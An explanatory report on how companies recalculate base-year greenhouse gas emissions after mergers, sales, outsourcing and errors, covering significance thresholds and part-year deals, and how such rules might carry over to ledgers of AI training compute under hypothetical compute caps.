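# Base-year recalculation after mergers, acquisitions and divestitures, and its use in training-compute ledgers

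## Base years, emissions inventories and training-compute ledgers

In greenhouse gas accounting, base-year recalculation means revising the emissions figure for the past year against which a company measures its progress. A company does this after it buys, merges with or sells a business, so that the old figure covers the same operations as the new one. A target such as "30% below 2020" means little if the company owns different factories today than it did in 2020. A government that tried to limit how much computation each developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may use to train models would face a similar difficulty, since AI labs also buy one another, split up and are sold.

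### What a company's inventory counts

A company's greenhouse gas inventory records its emissions for one year. Companies usually calculate these by multiplying the amount of some activity, such as fuel bought, by an emission factor, which is the emissions per unit of that activity. They seldom measure the gases directly. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* include a US factor of 8.78 kg of carbon dioxide per gallon of petrol, so a company whose vans burn a million gallons records 8,780 tonnes. Scope 1 covers emissions from the company's own sources, scope 2 covers those from generating the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 covers those of its suppliers and customers.

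A company reports emissions from the operations it owns or controls. It counts either a share of each operation's emissions in proportion to its stake, or all the emissions from the operations it controls and none from the rest.

A company's base year is the past year against which it compares later ones. Suppose a steelmaker emits 100,000 tonnes in its base year and a competitor emits 90,000, of which 40,000 come from a single mill. The steelmaker then buys the mill, and nothing else changes at either firm. The steelmaker's emissions inventory rises 40% to 140,000 tonnes and the competitor's falls 44% to 50,000, but the two firms together still emit 190,000 tonnes.

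Recalculation corrects this by moving the mill's 40,000 tonnes from the competitor's base year to the steelmaker's. The base-year figures become 140,000 and 50,000 tonnes, and both firms correctly show no change.

The sale of the mill is a structural change, meaning a transfer of ownership or control of emitting operations between companies. Had the steelmaker built a new mill instead, its extra emissions would count as organic growth and the base year would stay as it was. GHG Protocol gives the reason for treating the two cases differently: an operation that changes hands already existed in the base year, while a change in production is a real change in what reaches the atmosphere. Companies must recalculate only when the effect is large enough to pass a significance threshold, and they must apply the same policy whether it raises the base-year figure or lowers it. (Some events other than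 deals, such as the discovery of a large error, also call for recalculation.)

### The Greenhouse Gas Protocol and its revision

These rules come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a partnership of businesses, governments and non-governmental organisations. The World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development convene the partnership, which dates from 1998. It writes accounting standards, and governments and reporting programmes decide who must follow them.

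Many companies follow the GHG Protocol's standards. According to its *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026), more than 10,000 companies have emissions targets validated by the Science Based Targets initiative, and each first had to complete an inventory under the Protocol's standards. The international disclosure standard IFRS S2 also requires companies to report emissions under the Corporate Standard, and over 40 jurisdictions are adopting it or have proposed to.

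GHG Protocol published the Corporate Standard in 2001 and a revised edition, still the latest, in 2004. Appendix E, dated January 2005, sets out methods for recalculating a base year after a structural change. The revised edition and the appendix both remain in force.

A replacement is in development. In September 2025, GHG Protocol agreed to develop its standards jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has its own standard for company inventories, ISO 14064-1. The two bodies now plan a single standard under both their names. GHG Protocol expects to release a draft for consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the final text in the fourth quarter of 2028. It says both dates may change, and it attributes the latest change to the timetable mainly to the need to fit in ISO's procedures.

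The working group's review of base years covers how companies choose a base year, how they define the significance threshold and what they disclose about it, and how they treat a deal that closes mid-year. The group will also consider whether companies should report recalculations for structural changes separately from those for changes of method. It left all of this to the second of its two phases. The material in Appendix E will move into a separate guidance document, which GHG Protocol expects to publish after the standard and which cannot add requirements of its own. A company that closes a merger in 2027 will therefore still be using the 2004 and 2005 texts.

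### Training compute and the compute ledger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for speed, in operations per second.) As with emissions, the figure is usually calculated. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of that rate for 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

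Regulators are interested in training compute because models trained with more of it are generally more capable, and so potentially more dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models trained with a lot of compute may raise little concern and some trained with little may be hazardous. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so any limit in FLOP would tend to allow more capable models over time unless it was revised.

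A compute ledger records the training compute charged to each developer. A limit on individual models doesn't require a ledger, because an inspector can compare each training run with the limit. A limit on a developer's total compute does, because the inspector has to add up every run the developer made in the period. This requires a common unit for runs on different chips and a rule for deciding which developer each run belongs to, which mergers complicate.

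It is also debatable what each entry should include. A developer could report only the final training run and leave out failed attempts, or the training of a large model whose outputs it used to train a smaller one (distillation). To close such loopholes, particularly distillation, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, including work that was not strictly necessary to produce it. That principle covers a single project, but a ledger has to add up projects across a company and across years.

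The closest thing to a working design for a company-wide ledger is Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), which proposes that each AI company log all its computing work in a database. Each entry would record the hours of chip time, the type of chip, the time window and who ran the job. The company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and sort the work into categories, including serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and other research. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to withstand companies with a strong motive to cheat, but argue that further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%.

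Dean and Larsen's log counts chip-hours. A FLOP ledger would also need to record how heavily the chips were used, and its records would have to go back further. Dean and Larsen want to know how a company divides its compute in the current fortnight, and for that purpose it hardly matters who owned a cluster of chips two years ago.

### Three forms of cap

How much past training compute matters depends on the form of the limit. In the invented example below, a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training in 2026, which is both the base year and the start date, and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027.

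| Form of cap | What it limits | Arithmetic for this developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cap | Training compute in one year, at a fixed figure (here 4 × 10²⁶) | 4 × 10²⁶ − 3 × 10²⁶ = 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP left in 2027 |
| Base-year-relative cap | Training compute in one year, at a multiple of the developer's base-year use (here double) | 2 × (2 × 10²⁶) = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP allowed in 2027 |
| Cumulative cap | Total training compute since a start date (here 10²⁷) | 10²⁷ − (2 × 10²⁶ + 3 × 10²⁶) = 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP left for all later years |

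Only the base-year-relative cap uses a base year. In 2027 it happens to allow this developer the same amount of compute as the annual cap, so a reader of the ledger could not tell the two apart. After an acquisition, the two caps allow different amounts. Suppose the developer buys a smaller lab at the start of 2028, and that lab used 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in each of the two previous years.

Under the annual cap, the limit does not depend on either firm's history. The regulator has to decide whether the merged firm gets one allowance of 4 × 10²⁶ or keeps two, and recalculating 2026 would not help with that decision.

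Under the base-year-relative cap, recalculation does the same job as in the steel example. The buyer's base-year figure rises from 2 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ and its limit from 4 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶, which is what the two firms could use between them before the deal. Without recalculation, the buyer would have to fit the lab's work under its old limit. (This form of cap has an awkward feature of its own. A lab founded in 2027 has a base-year figure of zero, and double zero is zero, so the law would have to make some other provision for newcomers.)

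The cumulative cap applies to a running total rather than a base-year figure, and someone must decide whose total should include the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that the lab has already used. If it is added to the buyer's total, the buyer's remaining allowance falls from 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Adding an acquired lab's past compute use to the buyer's ledger loosens a cap set relative to a base year but tightens a cumulative cap. A buyer under the first kind of cap therefore gains if the lab's records show heavy use in 2026, while a buyer under the second gains if they show very little. An auditor would need to know which cap applied to judge whether the records were more likely to overstate or understate the lab's use.

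### Compute caps as of December 2026

These caps are hypothetical for now. Existing rules and many proposals do use compute figures, but mostly to decide who or what the rules cover. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes US and European Union initiatives in which training a model with compute above a threshold triggers duties to report, to evaluate the model's capabilities and to monitor incidents. The article recommends using a threshold this way, as a filter and a prompt for closer scrutiny. A developer that crosses such a threshold takes on obligations but may continue training, whereas exceeding a cap would be illegal.

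The legislative framework that the AI company Anthropic proposed in June 2026 also uses compute to decide which developers it covers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating companies instead of models, and suggests a company's total annual spending on AI research or on compute as a possible trigger. Applying that trigger would require something like a ledger, since a merger could push two small developers over the threshold together. The trigger would not limit how much compute either developer could use.

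Other proposals do set actual caps, but on individual models. Keep the Future Human, a set of policy proposals, would cap the training of any one model at 10²⁷ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and distillation towards the total. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents a draft treaty that would ban developing AI systems above a set amount of compute. A developer could train any number of models below such a limit, and buying another developer would not change the limit on any of them.

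Several proposals from the second half of 2026 apply to whole companies, and these come closest. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively suggests requiring AI companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. An auditor could check such rules with Dean and Larsen's log. However, a minimum share needs no adjustment after a merger, because if two companies each devote 70% of their compute to customers, so does the company they form. The AI Futures Project also lists absolute limits as a possible design but does not work one out.

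In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development and outlines legislation around five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to develop the next one. It does not limit the amount of compute. On pacing, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. Regulators would block a model that passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay gives no figures for them.

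Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. This, too, is essentially a limit on what a system can do.

None of these proposals would cap the total FLOP that one developer may use in a year or since a start date, and no law in force appears to do so. There also seems to be no published scheme that applies base-year recalculation to training compute. Rules for adjusting a compute ledger after a merger or sale therefore have to be drawn by analogy from emissions accounting and from laws that already divide a quota among firms. The analogy is imperfect because a mill keeps emitting under its new owner, whereas a training run that finished before the sale uses no more compute.

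## Which company changes trigger a recalculation

The rules on when to recalculate are in chapter 5 of the Corporate Standard, WBCSD's *Tracking Emissions Over Time*. (WBCSD is the World Business Council for Sustainable Development.) Every company that follows the Standard must write a recalculation policy. Four kinds of event then oblige the company to recalculate, provided they change its base-year emissions significantly:

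- mergers, acquisitions and divestitures
- outsourcing an activity that produces emissions, or bringing one in-house (insourcing)
- changes in calculation methods, or better data
- the discovery of errors

Mergers, acquisitions, divestitures and outsourcing are structural changes because they transfer an emitting activity from one company to another. A new method or a corrected error changes only a company's estimate of its emissions.

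### Deals, leases and outsourcing

A deal moves an operation's emissions from the seller's base year to the buyer's, as with the steel mill. In January 2002, the Spanish power company Endesa completed the sale of its 87.5% holding in Viesgo, part of its generation business, to the Italian company Enel. The sale included six power plants, and Endesa removed their historical emissions from its base year.

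If a company sells a business unit without recalculating its base-year emissions, an increase can look like a cut. WBCSD gives the example of a company with three business units, each of which emits 25 tonnes in the base year, for a total of 75. As output grows, each unit's emissions rise to 30 tonnes. The company then sells one unit and reports 60 tonnes, 15 less than the original base-year total. Without the sold unit, the base-year total is 50 tonnes, so emissions from the remaining units have risen by 10.

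The same subtraction removes a seller's credit for any emissions cuts it made at a plant before selling it. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that a member of the working group revising the Standard pointed this out in August 2026. The secretariat replied that recalculation is meant to make reported changes in emissions match actual ones, and that claims about investment in reductions may belong outside the inventory.

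Leases can also transfer control of an operation. *Tracking Emissions Over Time*, which adapts chapter 5 for the US Environmental Protection Agency's Climate Leaders programme, lists taking on or ending a lease as a separate trigger. A company that gives up a leased building has to treat the change as a divestiture, even if the building then stands empty and emits nothing.

A company must recalculate its base year after outsourcing if the outsourced emissions leave its inventory altogether. A retailer that replaces its delivery vans with a haulier's moves the emissions from scope 1 (its own sources) to scope 3 (its suppliers and customers). If the retailer does not report scope 3, the emissions disappear from its inventory and it must remove them from the base year too. If it does, its total and its base year stay the same. A company that switches from generating its own electricity to buying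 it does not need to recalculate, because the Standard requires everyone to report scope 2, which covers purchased energy.

This exemption works for a company that tracks only its total. A company with a separate base year for each scope has to move the emissions affected by a change like the retailer's from one scope's base-year figure to the other's. Such companies will become more common, because the Science Based Targets initiative's (SBTi) *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 Criteria* (2026) require companies to set separate targets for scopes 1 and 2, and larger companies to set one for scope 3 as well. The criteria therefore include shifts between scopes among the events that a company must check.

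In August 2026, GHG Protocol's working group considered whether every company should apply such shifts to its base year. In an indicative poll of 36 members, 19 would require it, 11 would recommend it, 3 were opposed and 3 abstained. One member asked whether the retailer should move its old van emissions to scope 3 or recalculate as if the haulier had made the deliveries in the base year. The two figures could differ because scope 3 data are generally of lower quality. Another member doubted that companies would have base-year records detailed enough to isolate one activity.

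### New methods, errors and other changes

A change of method can alter a company's reported emissions even when nothing has changed at its plants. Suppose a company uses 10 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year and applies a national average of 0.5 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which gives 5,000 tonnes. Its supplier then provides a more accurate figure of 0.4 kg, which also applies to the base year. If the company updates only the current year, it will report a 20% cut that didn't happen, so it should also restate the base year as 4,000 tonnes.

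If the supplier's figure had been 0.5 kg in the base year and had then fallen because the supplier closed a coal plant, the reduction would be real and the base year would stay at 5,000 tonnes. For this reason, GHG Protocol warns companies against applying the newest published emission factor to every year. Electricity grids change, so each year's electricity needs that year's factor.

Significant errors also trigger a recalculation, as do several small errors that are significant together. Chapter 5 also requires recalculation for any other change in the company that would otherwise make its figures inconsistent. One likely example is when a company stops counting a share of each joint venture's emissions and starts counting all the emissions of the ventures it controls. SBTi lists that change explicitly.

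The working group discussed whether a complete list of triggers could replace the catch-all. Of 36 members, 22 fully supported keeping the catch-all, 8 supported keeping it with minor edits, 5 opposed keeping it and 1 abstained. One opponent thought the Standard's general accounting principles already covered the unusual cases.

### Changes that leave the base year alone

Organic growth and decline never trigger a recalculation. They include changes in output or product mix and the opening or closing of plants that the company owns or controls. A company may therefore count the drop in emissions as a reduction if it closes a mill, but not if it sells the mill.

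Some cases are harder to classify. When a carmaker closes its foundry and buys castings from a supplier, the activity moves to another company, and the emissions may be as high as before. Under the definition of a structural change, this looks more like outsourcing than organic decline, even though a plant has closed. The classification matters less if the carmaker reports its suppliers' emissions in scope 3, because the emissions from casting stay in its total.

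A company also does not recalculate its base year when it buys or sells an operation that did not exist in that year. It can still revise later years, back to the year the operation started.

These exclusions have a weaker status than the triggers. Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard* (2025) lists every explicit requirement in the Standard, meaning those worded with "shall". The list includes the triggers but not the exclusions, because the exclusions come from the part of chapter 5 labelled as guidance. ISO 14064-1 is stricter on organic change. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group* (2025), a set of meeting slides, the ISO standard forbids companies to recalculate for changes in production levels, including openings and closures. GHG Protocol and ISO will have to choose between the two wordings in their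 joint standard.

### Four events in tonnes

Suppose a cement company emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020, its base year, and its original plants still emit that amount in 2025. The table shows four things that might happen on 1 January 2025, each taken separately.

| Event | 2025 inventory (tonnes) | 2020 figure after the event (tonnes) | Change since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a plant that emitted 20,000 tonnes in 2020 and emits 24,000 in 2025 | 124,000 | 120,000 | +3.3% |
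| Sells a plant that emitted 20,000 tonnes in 2020 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0% |
| Opens a new plant that emits 24,000 tonnes | 124,000 | 100,000 | +24% |
| Buys a company founded in 2022 whose plant emits 24,000 tonnes | 124,000 | 100,000 | +24% |

The two purchases result in the same 2025 inventory but very different growth. When the buyer purchases the older plant, it adds the plant's 2020 emissions, which are 4,000 tonnes lower than its current emissions. If that growth happened before the sale, the buyer's record still includes it, even though the previous owner was responsible. If the plant had cut its emissions before the sale, the buyer's record would include the cut too.

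Buying the young company affects the buyer's figures in the same way as building a plant. This makes sense as a measure of emissions to the atmosphere, since the plant's emissions are all new since 2020. It is less obviously fair to the buyer, which did not add to those emissions. This case would come up often in a compute ledger, because many AI labs are only a few years old.

Under this rule, growth can also go uncounted if the two firms use different base years. Suppose the young plant's first owner built it in 2022 and measures its emissions against 2020. The plant's 24,000 tonnes have therefore counted as growth. The buyer measures against 2023. After the sale, the first owner's inventory falls by 24,000 tonnes, but its base-year figure stays the same because the plant did not exist in 2020. The buyer adds 24,000 tonnes to both its current inventory and its 2023 figure, so neither company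 now shows any growth from the plant. Giving every company the same base year avoids this problem.

### Who sets the significance threshold

All the triggers depend on significance, which the Corporate Standard does not define. Each company chooses and discloses its own test, which may be a number, a qualitative criterion or both. An outside verifier checks whether the company followed its own policy but is not asked to judge whether the threshold is sensible. Two companies that make identical deals can therefore properly treat them differently.

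Programmes that use the Standard can set a numerical threshold. WBCSD cites the California Climate Action Registry, which set its threshold at 10% of base-year emissions and counted all changes since the company had established its base year. According to GHG Protocol (2025), a member told the working group in September 2025 that some companies recalculate for any acquisition or divestiture without considering a threshold.

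The best-known threshold is 5%, largely because of SBTi. Version 1.2 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard required companies' recalculation policies to set it at 5% or less. A company without a policy had to agree to apply 5%. SBTi has since issued Versions 1.3 and 1.3.1, which it describes as non-substantive revisions.

SBTi published Version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard in June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 February 2027. According to SBTi's *Continuing Use of Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 1.3.1* (2026), companies may still set targets under the old version until January 2028, and those targets will stay valid for their full cycle. The two sets of rules will therefore overlap for several years.

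Version 2.0 requires a company to recalculate when the cumulative effect of its changes reaches 5% of base-year emissions in any one scope. It has to check for this whenever it makes a deal, changes how it counts joint ventures or shifts emissions between scopes. It checks for new methods and errors only at the end of the target cycle, which normally lasts five years. SBTi also requires the company to submit the recalculated inventory for review, so that a validation body can decide whether the existing targets still meet the standard. Larger companies must also have the new figures independently assured.

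A high threshold saves a company recalculation work but allows larger distortions. With a 10% threshold, a company could sell operations responsible for 9% of its base-year emissions and report a 9% reduction. With a 5% threshold, the most it could report this way is just under 5%. The threshold therefore matters most to companies with modest targets, because a few percentage points are a large share of the cut they promised.

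### How small deals add up

If a company tests each deal separately, a series of small deals can together exceed any threshold without triggering a recalculation. Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in its base year and then buys one business a year for five years. Each business emitted 2,000 tonnes in the base year, equal to 2% of the company's own emissions that year, and still emits the same amount. The table shows the company's base-year figure after each deal under three policies. In the 5% column, the company starts a new running total whenever it recalculates.

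| Deals so far | Inventory (tonnes) | Base year, 5% threshold, each deal tested alone | Base year, 5% threshold, deals added up | Base year, 10% threshold, deals added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 104,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 106,000 | 100,000 | 106,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 108,000 | 100,000 | 106,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 110,000 | 100,000 | 106,000 | 110,000 |

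If the company tests each deal separately, none triggers a recalculation, and its emissions appear to have grown by 10%. With a cumulative threshold of 5%, the third deal brings the total to 6%, and the company adds all three businesses to its base year. The last two deals come to 4,000 tonnes, or 3.8% of the recalculated base year, so the company doesn't add them until further deals bring the total to 5%. With a cumulative threshold of 10%, emissions appear to have grown by 8% after four deals, but the fifth triggers a recalculation that removes the growth.

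Testing small deals one at a time makes buyers' emissions appear to rise and sellers' emissions appear to fall. A company that sold five businesses, each responsible for 2% of its base-year emissions, would report a 10% cut without reducing anything. A company close to missing a target would therefore have a reason to sell in small pieces.

Chapter 5 guards against this by stating that several minor structural changes can be significant together, but it gives no rule for when the running total starts again. If the company in the table kept counting from the original base year after the third deal, every later purchase, however small, would put it over 5% and require another recalculation. Under SBTi's Version 2.0, the count can run for only one target cycle, because the company then adopts a recent year as its new target base year.

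In the August meeting, one member asked how companies should treat changes that become significant only over several years. The secretariat answered that the existing Standard is already meant to cover them, but conceded that the new draft may need to be clearer. Another member worried that companies with many small changes could have to recalculate constantly.

The current Standard also lets companies that grow through acquisitions limit the work of recalculation by using a rolling base year, which moves forward at regular intervals. The working group wants to abolish this option in its present form. In a survey reported by GHG Protocol, 41 of 47 members agreed, and some argued that companies could use a rolling base year to hide poor performance.

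### The proposed 5% maximum

A subgroup of the working group proposed a common threshold in May 2025. When asked what the number should be if the Standard had one, 9 of 11 members chose 5% and 2 abstained. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2025), supporters thought that differing thresholds made companies hard to compare, and that a number in the Standard would help staff persuade colleagues that a recalculation was necessary. One member preferred a recommendation to a requirement, because companies with several years of planned acquisitions may need some flexibility.

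By August 2026 the full group was voting on a recommended maximum threshold. A company could still choose a lower threshold, and choosing a higher one would go against the recommendation but break no rule. The group was also voting on how to apply the threshold.

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Recommend a maximum threshold of 5% of scope 1, 2 or 3 emissions | 24 of 35 in favour, 6 opposed, 5 abstained |
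| Test each scope separately, and recalculate only those over the threshold | 17 of 36 would require it, 9 would recommend it, 7 opposed, 3 abstained |
| Use one threshold for all kinds of event | 18 of 36 would require it, 12 would recommend it, 3 opposed, 3 abstained |

These polls were indicative, and none of the results is an adopted rule. Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* reports that stakeholders of both GHG Protocol and ISO will have a say in the final edition. Until that edition takes effect, companies outside a programme such as SBTi's may still set their own threshold. The polls also show less agreement on a separate test for each scope than on the 5% figure, since fewer than half of the members would require one.

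The case for testing scopes separately is that scope 3 is often far larger than the others and can hide changes in them. For example, a company with base-year emissions of 10,000 tonnes in scope 1, 10,000 in scope 2 and 480,000 in scope 3 might buy a factory whose base-year emissions were 2,000, 300 and 12,000 tonnes respectively. The factory adds less than 3% to the company's total, so a single test would not trigger a recalculation. But it adds 20% to scope 1, so a separate test of that scope would.

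One member objected to recalculating only the scopes that pass the threshold. In this example, the factory adds 3% to scope 2 and 2.5% to scope 3, so the company would add the factory's direct emissions to its base year but leave out emissions from the factory's electricity and suppliers. SBTi appears to avoid this in Version 2.0, where a company that passes 5% in any one scope must recalculate its whole inventory.

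Using one threshold for all events was less controversial. It would stop a company from applying, for example, 5% to acquisitions and 10% to its own mistakes. The subgroup also intended companies to add up changes across types of event, so under a 5% threshold, an acquisition worth 3% and a correction worth 3% would together require recalculation.

Several members objected to using any percentage threshold. One pointed out that 5% of one company's emissions may exceed another's entire inventory. Under a 5% threshold, a company that emits 100 million tonnes could ignore a transfer of 4 million, while one that emits 20,000 tonnes would have to recalculate for a transfer of 1,000. A percentage is still the natural measure for judging a company against its own target, which is usually a percentage too, but it is a poor guide to how many tonnes are missing from the public record.

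Another member observed that an error too small to pass the threshold can decide whether a company has met its target. For example, a company that promised a 30% cut from 100,000 tonnes and now emits 69,500 has met its target with a cut of 30.5%. If it then discovers that its true base-year emissions were 98,000 tonnes, the cut is only 29.1% and it has missed the target. But the error is 2%, so a 5% threshold would not require a recalculation. The member concluded that companies must also assess changes qualitatively, and opposed writing a prescriptive number into the Standard. A second member replied that a number is still useful as a guideline because it gives readers a rough idea of what threshold is reasonable. The two positions are compatible, since a standard could recommend 5% and separately require recalculation for any smaller change that reverses the result of a target.

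Another difficulty is that the data are uncertain, especially in scope 3, where companies rely on information from firms they do not control. One objection in the earlier survey of the full group was that the uncertainty in a company's calculated emissions may be larger than the threshold. If a scope 3 figure could be wrong by 20%, recalculating it for a 5% change implies more precision than the data can support. However, removing a plant from the inventory changes the figure in a known direction, and measurement error may affect both years alike and partly cancel out.

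Whether a company may net an acquisition against a divestiture is also unsettled. Suppose a company with base-year emissions of 100,000 tonnes buys a plant that emitted 7,000 tonnes that year and sells one that emitted 6,000. Either deal alone would exceed a 5% threshold, but the net change is 1%. When a member raised the question in August, the secretariat said the subgroup had not specifically considered it, and suggested a possible rule that any single event above the threshold triggers recalculation. That rule would settle this case, but not one where the plants bought and sold each emitted 3,000 tonnes, because the changes total 6% if added and zero if netted.

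Netting does little harm to a comparison of totals, since the base year is wrong only by the net amount. It does more harm if the company has changed its line of business. If a firm sells a cement works and buys an airline with equal emissions, its base-year total would still be right, but the base year would describe a different company. The member who raised the issue favoured netting except where the deals change the nature of the business. SBTi's Version 2.0 measures the cumulative effect of changes on each scope's total, which suggests a net figure, but its criterion on recalculation does not mention netting.

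## Part-year deals and missing records

The worked examples so far assume that deals close at the start of a year. Most deals close partway through one, so the buyer has to decide how many months of the new business's emissions to count. Appendix E to the Corporate Standard covers this decision. The buyer may also find that the business kept no emissions records in the base year. The existing standards offer only scattered advice on missing records, and the working group has drafted an ordered list of options.

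### The all-year and pro-rata methods

Appendix E explains the choice with two imaginary companies. Company A emits 10 tonnes every year, and year 1 is its base year. Company B emits 1 tonne in year 1, 2 tonnes in year 2, and 3 tonnes in each of years 3 and 4. A buys B on 30 June of year 2.

Under the all-year method, A counts B's emissions for the whole of both years. A's year 2 report shows 11 tonnes for year 1 and 12 for year 2.

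Under the pro-rata method, A counts B's emissions only from the date of the deal. B emits 1 tonne from July to December of year 2, so A reports 11 tonnes for that year. To keep the comparison fair, A adds only half of B's base-year emissions to its own, which gives 10.5 tonnes. Once A has owned B for a full year, it recalculates again and adds the halves of B's emissions that it had left out.

| Method and report | Year 1 (base year) | Year 2 | Year 3 |
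|---|---|---|---|
| All-year, year 2 report | 11 | 12 | |
| Pro-rata, year 2 report | 10.5 | 11 | |
| All-year, year 3 report | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Pro-rata, year 3 report | 11 | 12 | 13 |

In the year 2 report, emissions appear to have grown by 9.1% under the all-year method and 4.8% under the pro-rata method. In the year 3 report, both methods give the same growth figure, because the base year is still year 1 and A has now added all of B's emissions to it, whether in one step or two.

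Chapter 5 of the Standard recommends the all-year method because it avoids the second recalculation. With the pro-rata method, a buyer would also need monthly figures for both years or would have to assume, as in the example, that B emits evenly through the year.

The drawback of the all-year method is that it doesn't match the company's financial accounts. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #12* (2026) notes that under international accounting rules a buyer includes a new subsidiary only from the date it takes control. Suppose A has sales of $100 million a year and B has $20 million. A's accounts for year 2 show $110 million, because they include only six months of B's sales. Dividing A's all-year emissions of 12 tonnes by that revenue gives 0.109 tonnes per million dollars. The pro-rata method gives 0.100, the same as for the two businesses combined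 over a full year. One member of the subgroup working on base years suggested in March 2026 that people who read emissions reports alongside financial ones may find the pro-rata method more intuitive.

None of the other frameworks that GHG Protocol's staff reviewed covered the timing of a recalculation after a mid-year deal. The staff reviewed ISO 14064-1, the international and European disclosure standards, the Global Reporting Initiative's climate standard, and SBTi's Version 1.3 and a draft of Version 2.0.

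### Recalculating at once or a year later

Chapter 5 recommends recalculating in the year of the deal, but allows a company to wait until the following year if it has to, for example because it lacks data for the business it bought.

If A waits, it leaves B out of its year 2 report, which shows 10 tonnes for both years. Under the all-year method, the year 3 report then shows 11, 12 and 13 tonnes, as before. Under the pro-rata method, the full figures appear one report later. A has to leave B out of both years while it waits, or the purchase would look like growth.

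With a fixed base year, then, the choice of method and timing affects one or two reports and no more.

### Why a rolling base year gives four answers

With a rolling base year, a company compares each year with the one before, so it never has to reconstruct emissions from a decade ago.

However, the four combinations of method and timing now give permanently different results. The table applies each of them to A and B.

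| Method and timing | Year 2 report | Year 3 report | Year 4 report | Total growth reported | B's data from before the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-year, same year | 11 → 12 | 12 → 13 | 13 → 13 | 2 tonnes | 18 months |
| Pro-rata, same year | 10.5 → 11 | 12 → 13 | 13 → 13 | 1.5 tonnes | 12 months |
| All-year, year after | 10 → 10 | 12 → 13 | 13 → 13 | 1 tonne | 6 months |
| Pro-rata, year after | 10 → 10 | 11 → 11.5 | 13 → 13 | 0.5 tonnes | None |

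The results differ because A never returns to year 1. B's emissions rose by 1 tonne between years 1 and 2, and only the year 2 report compares those years. If that report leaves out some or all of the increase, no later report adds it back.

The last column compares the combinations as Appendix E does, by how much data each includes from before A controlled B. The all-year method with immediate recalculation includes all of year 1 and the first half of year 2. The pro-rata method with a year's delay compares July to December of year 2 with the same months of year 3, and A owned B throughout both periods.

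The best result depends on what the figures are for. If they are meant to show how A has managed the businesses it controls, there is a case for leaving out what B did under its previous owner. If they are meant to show what happened to the emissions, only the first combination captures the full 2 tonnes. Companies also have some room to choose the method that makes them look best. That would be the pro-rata method with a delay for a company that buys businesses with rising emissions, and the all-year method without a delay for one that buys businesses with falling emissions.

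The working group's proposal to abolish the rolling base year in its present form would remove this problem. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #9* (2025) lists objections to the proposal, some of which are narrow. One is that companies should still be able to move the base year forward at longer intervals. The base year would then stay fixed within each interval, so the problem would arise only for deals near the end of one. Another is that a rolling base year may suit sectors that change quickly.

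Selling a business raises the same choices in reverse. Suppose A had owned B from the start and sold it on 30 June of year 2. Under the all-year method, A removes B from both years and reports 10 tonnes for each. Under the pro-rata method, A keeps B's emissions for January to June of each year, reports 10.5 and 11 tonnes, and removes the rest in the next report. With a fixed base year, both methods end at 10 tonnes for every year. With a rolling base year, the pro-rata method leaves a half-tonne increase on A's record. That increase never appears under the all-year method, even though A controlled B at the time. Waiting a year is harder for a seller, which would need six months of emissions data from the new owner to report B for the whole of year 2.

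### The disagreement over timing

In March 2026, the subgroup discussed whether to keep the existing timing rules, and the recommendation to recalculate in the year of the deal met strong resistance. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #12* (2026), one member said that large companies often have structural changes every year, at any time of year, and that a buyer typically can't get a full year's data in the year of the deal. This member wanted companies to recalculate after their first full year of control. Others agreed, and some thought that a written explanation would be enough for the year of the deal and that part-year figures were not worth the work.

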